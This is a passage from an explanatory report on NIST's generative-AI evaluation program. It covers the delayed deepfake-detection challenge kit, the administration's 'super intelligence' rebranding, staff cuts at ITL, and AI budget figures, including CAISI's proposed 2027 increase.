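NIST wants to eventually have hundreds of tests, including some on government data that is sensitive but unclassified. It gives no dates for the phases and says they depend on its capacity and on how many partners take part.

In both AITE and the 2026 text challenge, NIST runs other people's systems on hidden data. This protects the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes or ambiguity. Ambiguity was a problem in the code pilot, where NIST had to rewrite unclear specifications after the first round.

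### Guardians of Forensic Evidence

Guardians of Forensic Evidence is intended to help forensic examiners judge whether their deepfake detectors are reliable. It predates the Action Plan that made it a federal priority. Guan, Zhang and Horan (2024) presented the idea in *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* at a NIST forensics conference that year, when all three worked in ITL's Information Access Division.

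In March 2026 NIST said it would form a working group of forensic specialists, consult experts at the US Secret Service, and release a first "challenge kit" in September. On NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* page, last updated on 17 August 2026, the kit has three parts:

- a sample set of real and manipulated media
- software for scoring a detector's answers
- a guide to designing a test and writing up the results for a court

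The kit does not seem to have been released. In August, a month before the kit was due, the page had no download or release date. NIST had also not yet published a planned request for information about the tools examiners use and how they work, although the answers would presumably help it design the kit. There has been no public sign of a release since then, and NIST has not explained the delay.

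NIST wants examiners to run these tests themselves. They would test detectors trained on older kinds of fakes against both older and newer ones, including blurred images and compressed video. This should be more realistic than testing on clean images from a familiar generator. NIST cites a 45–50% drop in detector performance between academic tests and practical use on its GenAI deepfake page.

In March, NIST wanted a benchmark that was "courtroom ready," but in August it described the kit more modestly, as an educational sample to help examiners build tests for their own agencies. A good score on the sample would not show that a detector is reliable enough for a particular case.

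### Why the GenAI site now says "super intelligence"

Walker (2026) reports in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* that Trump announced the new name for AI in a speech at the United Nations on 22 September 2026. A week later he put it into an executive order. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, the order exempts existing rules, contracts and grants, and gives Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

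By 25 October NIST had changed the GenAI site to refer to "generative super intelligence" and "super intelligence content." The edit looks hasty, since the site now calls GenAI "an super intelligence" program, with the "an" left over from "artificial." NIST has reworded its descriptions of ARIA and AITE in the same way.

The new wording could mislead readers, because "superintelligence" usually means intelligence beyond that of humans. None of the GenAI challenges tests for that.

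## How have budget and staff cuts at NIST affected the program?

The effect is hard to measure because public budget documents don't list GenAI separately. The AI section of NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives a total and an amount for CAISI, but no budget or staff count for GenAI. Any effect on the program has to be inferred from changes at ITL, the laboratory that runs it, and in NIST's overall AI budget.

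ITL lost nearly a quarter of its staff in about a year, while Congress increased the AI budget. GenAI has therefore more likely been short of people than of money, but NIST does not appear to have blamed a shortage of either for the program's delays.

### Staff losses at NIST and ITL

The first dismissals probably did little direct damage to GenAI. In March 2025 NIST fired 73 probationary employees, who have fewer job protections because they are new to their positions. Axios reported that 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices, which manage federal support for the semiconductor industry, and that none were technical staff.

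*Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026) reports that NIST's workforce shrank by 17% in 2025. More than 700 people left, only about 80 of them through the deferred resignation program, which let employees resign and keep their pay for several months. The federal data Zhang used show no completed layoffs at NIST through a "reduction in force," the formal process for eliminating government jobs.

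NIST also had little chance to replace the people who left. Trump froze federal hiring in January 2025, and the freeze now has no end date. At the science agencies in Zhang's comparison, new hires in 2025 made up no more than 2% of the workforce.

ITL seems to have lost a larger share of its staff than NIST as a whole. In January 2026 its director, Kevin Stine, told a federal advisory board that the laboratory had 289 people and had lost about 89 over the past year (CyberScoop, *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities*, 2026). If ITL hired almost nobody in that time, it started with about 378 people and lost 24% of them.

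That figure covers the whole laboratory, including its large cybersecurity programs. GenAI could have lost several people or none.

The effect of such losses is clearer in another ITL program, which checks whether commercial encryption products meet federal standards. Its last 30 validations took an average of 348 days each. The program's manager, David Hawes, said NIST had cut the backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, but that it would have been "a lot better off" without the recent departures. There is no similar public statement about GenAI.

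### How ITL now sets priorities

Stine said the cuts were "forcing a very focused discussion on prioritization of our activities." He gave top priority to critical and emerging technologies, anything that fits NIST's new strategy, and the administration's priorities, and said ITL would "adequately resource those."

There is a reasonable case for including GenAI on that list, since AI is one of NIST's critical and emerging technologies and NIST has tied the program to Trump's AI Action Plan. But so much of ITL's work involves AI that Stine still has to choose among AI projects, and CyberScoop's account of the meeting does not mention GenAI.

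### Limits on non-US researchers

In February 2026 NIST faced another possible loss of staff. According to Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026), managers were telling researchers from abroad that they could stay for only three years, including time already served. Several researchers said the director of NIST's Physical Measurement Laboratory confirmed the policy at a staff meeting on 4 February, but NIST scientists had seen nothing in writing.

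Sources told the magazine that in late March NIST would start reviewing people from "high-risk" countries, including China, Iran and Russia. Reviews of people from other countries would follow later in the year. NIST researchers estimated that several hundred of their colleagues were not US citizens. Graduate students were especially vulnerable because a PhD often takes five years or more.

The plan may have softened. According to one NIST physicist, senior managers told scientists on 24 February that decisions were not final, which raised hopes of exemptions.

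No effect on GenAI is documented. The reported disruption was mainly in physics and quantum research. NIST did not answer the magazine's questions about how many people the policy would affect. A three-year limit could hurt GenAI if it depends on visiting researchers from abroad, but NIST has not published the figures needed to judge that.

### Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts

NIST's core research budget has fallen much less than its staff. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the budget at $857.2 million in fiscal 2025 and $843.9 million in fiscal 2026, a cut of about 1.5%. (A fiscal year starts on 1 October of the previous calendar year.) The White House had asked for $707.2 million in 2026, a cut of 17.5%. These figures leave out local projects that members of Congress add to the budget.

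Trump signed the 2026 funding into law on 23 January, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). Stine had called the cut to NIST's laboratories "relatively good numbers" compared with other proposals he had seen.

NIST also chose to protect critical and emerging technologies, cybersecurity, communications and measurement services, and to spread the reduction across its other work. Its AI budget rose from $51 million in 2025 to $56 million in 2026, and its authorized AI positions rose from 81 to 93. Over the same period, positions across NIST's research account fell from 2,675 to 2,450.

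In 2025, NIST committed $38.2 million of its $51 million in AI funding, or about 75%, while commitments across its research account came to about 98% of that year's funding. For 2026, it planned to commit $70 million to AI, $14 million more than Congress had provided, presumably using money left over from 2025.

Unfilled jobs explain only part of the unused $12.8 million. NIST had the equivalent of 67 full-time AI employees in 2025, 14 fewer than authorized. Even at $169,279 each, the highest salary in its request for new AI staff, 14 more people would cost about $2.4 million before benefits. Contracts or grants that NIST did not sign that year may account for much of the rest.

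None of this shows that GenAI had all the money it needed, or that the money arrived on time. The 2026 law took effect almost four months into the fiscal year, and Gates and Szakal's slides of 27 March still listed NIST's spending plan as under review by the executive branch.

### The proposed increase for CAISI

The White House's 2027 budget request includes $73 million for AI at NIST. AI is the only NIST program that would get an increase. The request would make a large cut to the agency's research overall, with quantum research losing 32% and biotechnology 35%.

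The entire AI increase is for CAISI. NIST first adjusts the 2026 AI budget for inflation, from $56 million to $56.9 million, and then adds $16.1 million for the center. Subtracting CAISI's share leaves the amount for the rest of NIST's AI work, which presumably includes GenAI:

| | 2026 budget, adjusted for inflation | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI work | $56.9 million | $73 million | +$16.1 million |
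| CAISI | about $11 million | about $27 million | +$16.1 million |
| Everything else | about $46 million | about $46 million | none |

The request therefore proposes level funding, after inflation, for the part that includes GenAI, with no cut to pay for CAISI. The figure for everything else was about $45 million before the inflation adjustment, so it might rise slightly in nominal dollars.

Other documents give slightly different amounts with the same result. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), from members of Congress, lists $55 million for AI and $10 million for CAISI in 2026, which also leaves $45 million. *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), a set of NIST slides from June, lists the AI increase as $17 million because NIST counts from the original $56 million.

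The $46 million total doesn't show how much GenAI receives. If GenAI cost $3 million a year, for example, NIST could double that by taking $3 million from another AI project, or close GenAI and spend its money on something else, and the total would still be $46 million. GenAI shares the money with programs such as ARIA and, since July 2026, probably AITE.

CAISI would also get all 34 new positions, which include AI evaluation scientists, engineers and specialists in offensive cybersecurity. About $11 million of the new money would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign AI systems. The other $5 million would go to research and published evaluations of leading models, including work to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values."

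NIST also attached a target to CAISI's increase. It expects to publish eight reports on leading AI models in 2027 with the extra money, or four without it. The AI section of the request has no target for GenAI, so Congress could not use that section to tell whether the program was falling behind.

### What Congress has done with the 2027 request

Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by mid-November 2026. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). House Republicans proposed much smaller cuts to science agencies than the White House wanted (McKenzie, *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump*, 2026). But the House figure for NIST's laboratories, $725.4 million according to NIST's June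 slides, was slightly below the $729.2 million that the White House requested.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill on 12 November. According to its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, the bill would give NIST $1.1 billion in total, compared with a White House request of $853.9 million. The summary has no figure for AI or CAISI and does not separate laboratory research from local projects, so it does not show what GenAI might receive.

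Congress passed a temporary funding bill on 1 September to keep agencies open through 11 December (Roll Call, *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat*, 2026). Such bills usually continue funding at about the previous year's level, so CAISI's increase would normally have to wait for a full-year budget.

On 25 June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would give CAISI a more permanent role by writing it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize funding for the center, but Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

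### The 2025 government shutdown

A lapse in funding shut down much of the federal government from 1 October to 12 November 2025. Registration for the text challenge was originally due to open during the shutdown, but NIST does not appear to have linked the delay in opening it, or any other GenAI date, to the lapse.

The six-week shutdown could have caused only part of the delay, because registration opened nearly five months late. The code pilot was between rounds at the time.

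The departments of Commerce, Energy, and Health and Human Services also issued a combined total of about 1,300 layoff notices during the shutdown, Zhang reports. It is unclear whether any went to NIST staff. The law that reopened the government canceled notices issued during the shutdown and generally barred new ones through 30 January 2026, according to *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor.

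### Is GenAI protected, or has CAISI outgrown it?

GenAI may be better protected from cuts because it is an AI program. Congress increased NIST's AI budget in 2026 while cutting its overall research budget, and the White House wants to increase AI funding again. ITL's director has promised to fund the administration's priorities. A small program that tests AI is probably safer than a small program in basic measurement science, which faces large cuts.

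The other reading is that GenAI is a minor program that CAISI has outgrown. The 2027 request would raise CAISI's share of the AI budget from about 19% to 37% and give the center every new position. CAISI also has a bill in Congress and a target for published reports.

Both are partly right, because AI as a whole is protected but CAISI is the part the administration wants to expand. But CAISI's proposed budget increase cannot explain GenAI's delays so far. The text challenge had already been delayed twice by June 2026, in a fiscal year when CAISI had about $11 million and the rest of NIST's AI work had about four times as much.

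The loss of staff is a more plausible cause of the delays. Running other teams' software for the text challenge adds to NIST's work, and ITL has far fewer people to do it. The division that runs GenAI also launched AITE during the delays. It may have had staff to spare, or it may have moved people from GenAI to AITE. If it moved them, more money for CAISI would make little difference, because GenAI was losing staff to another program within ITL.
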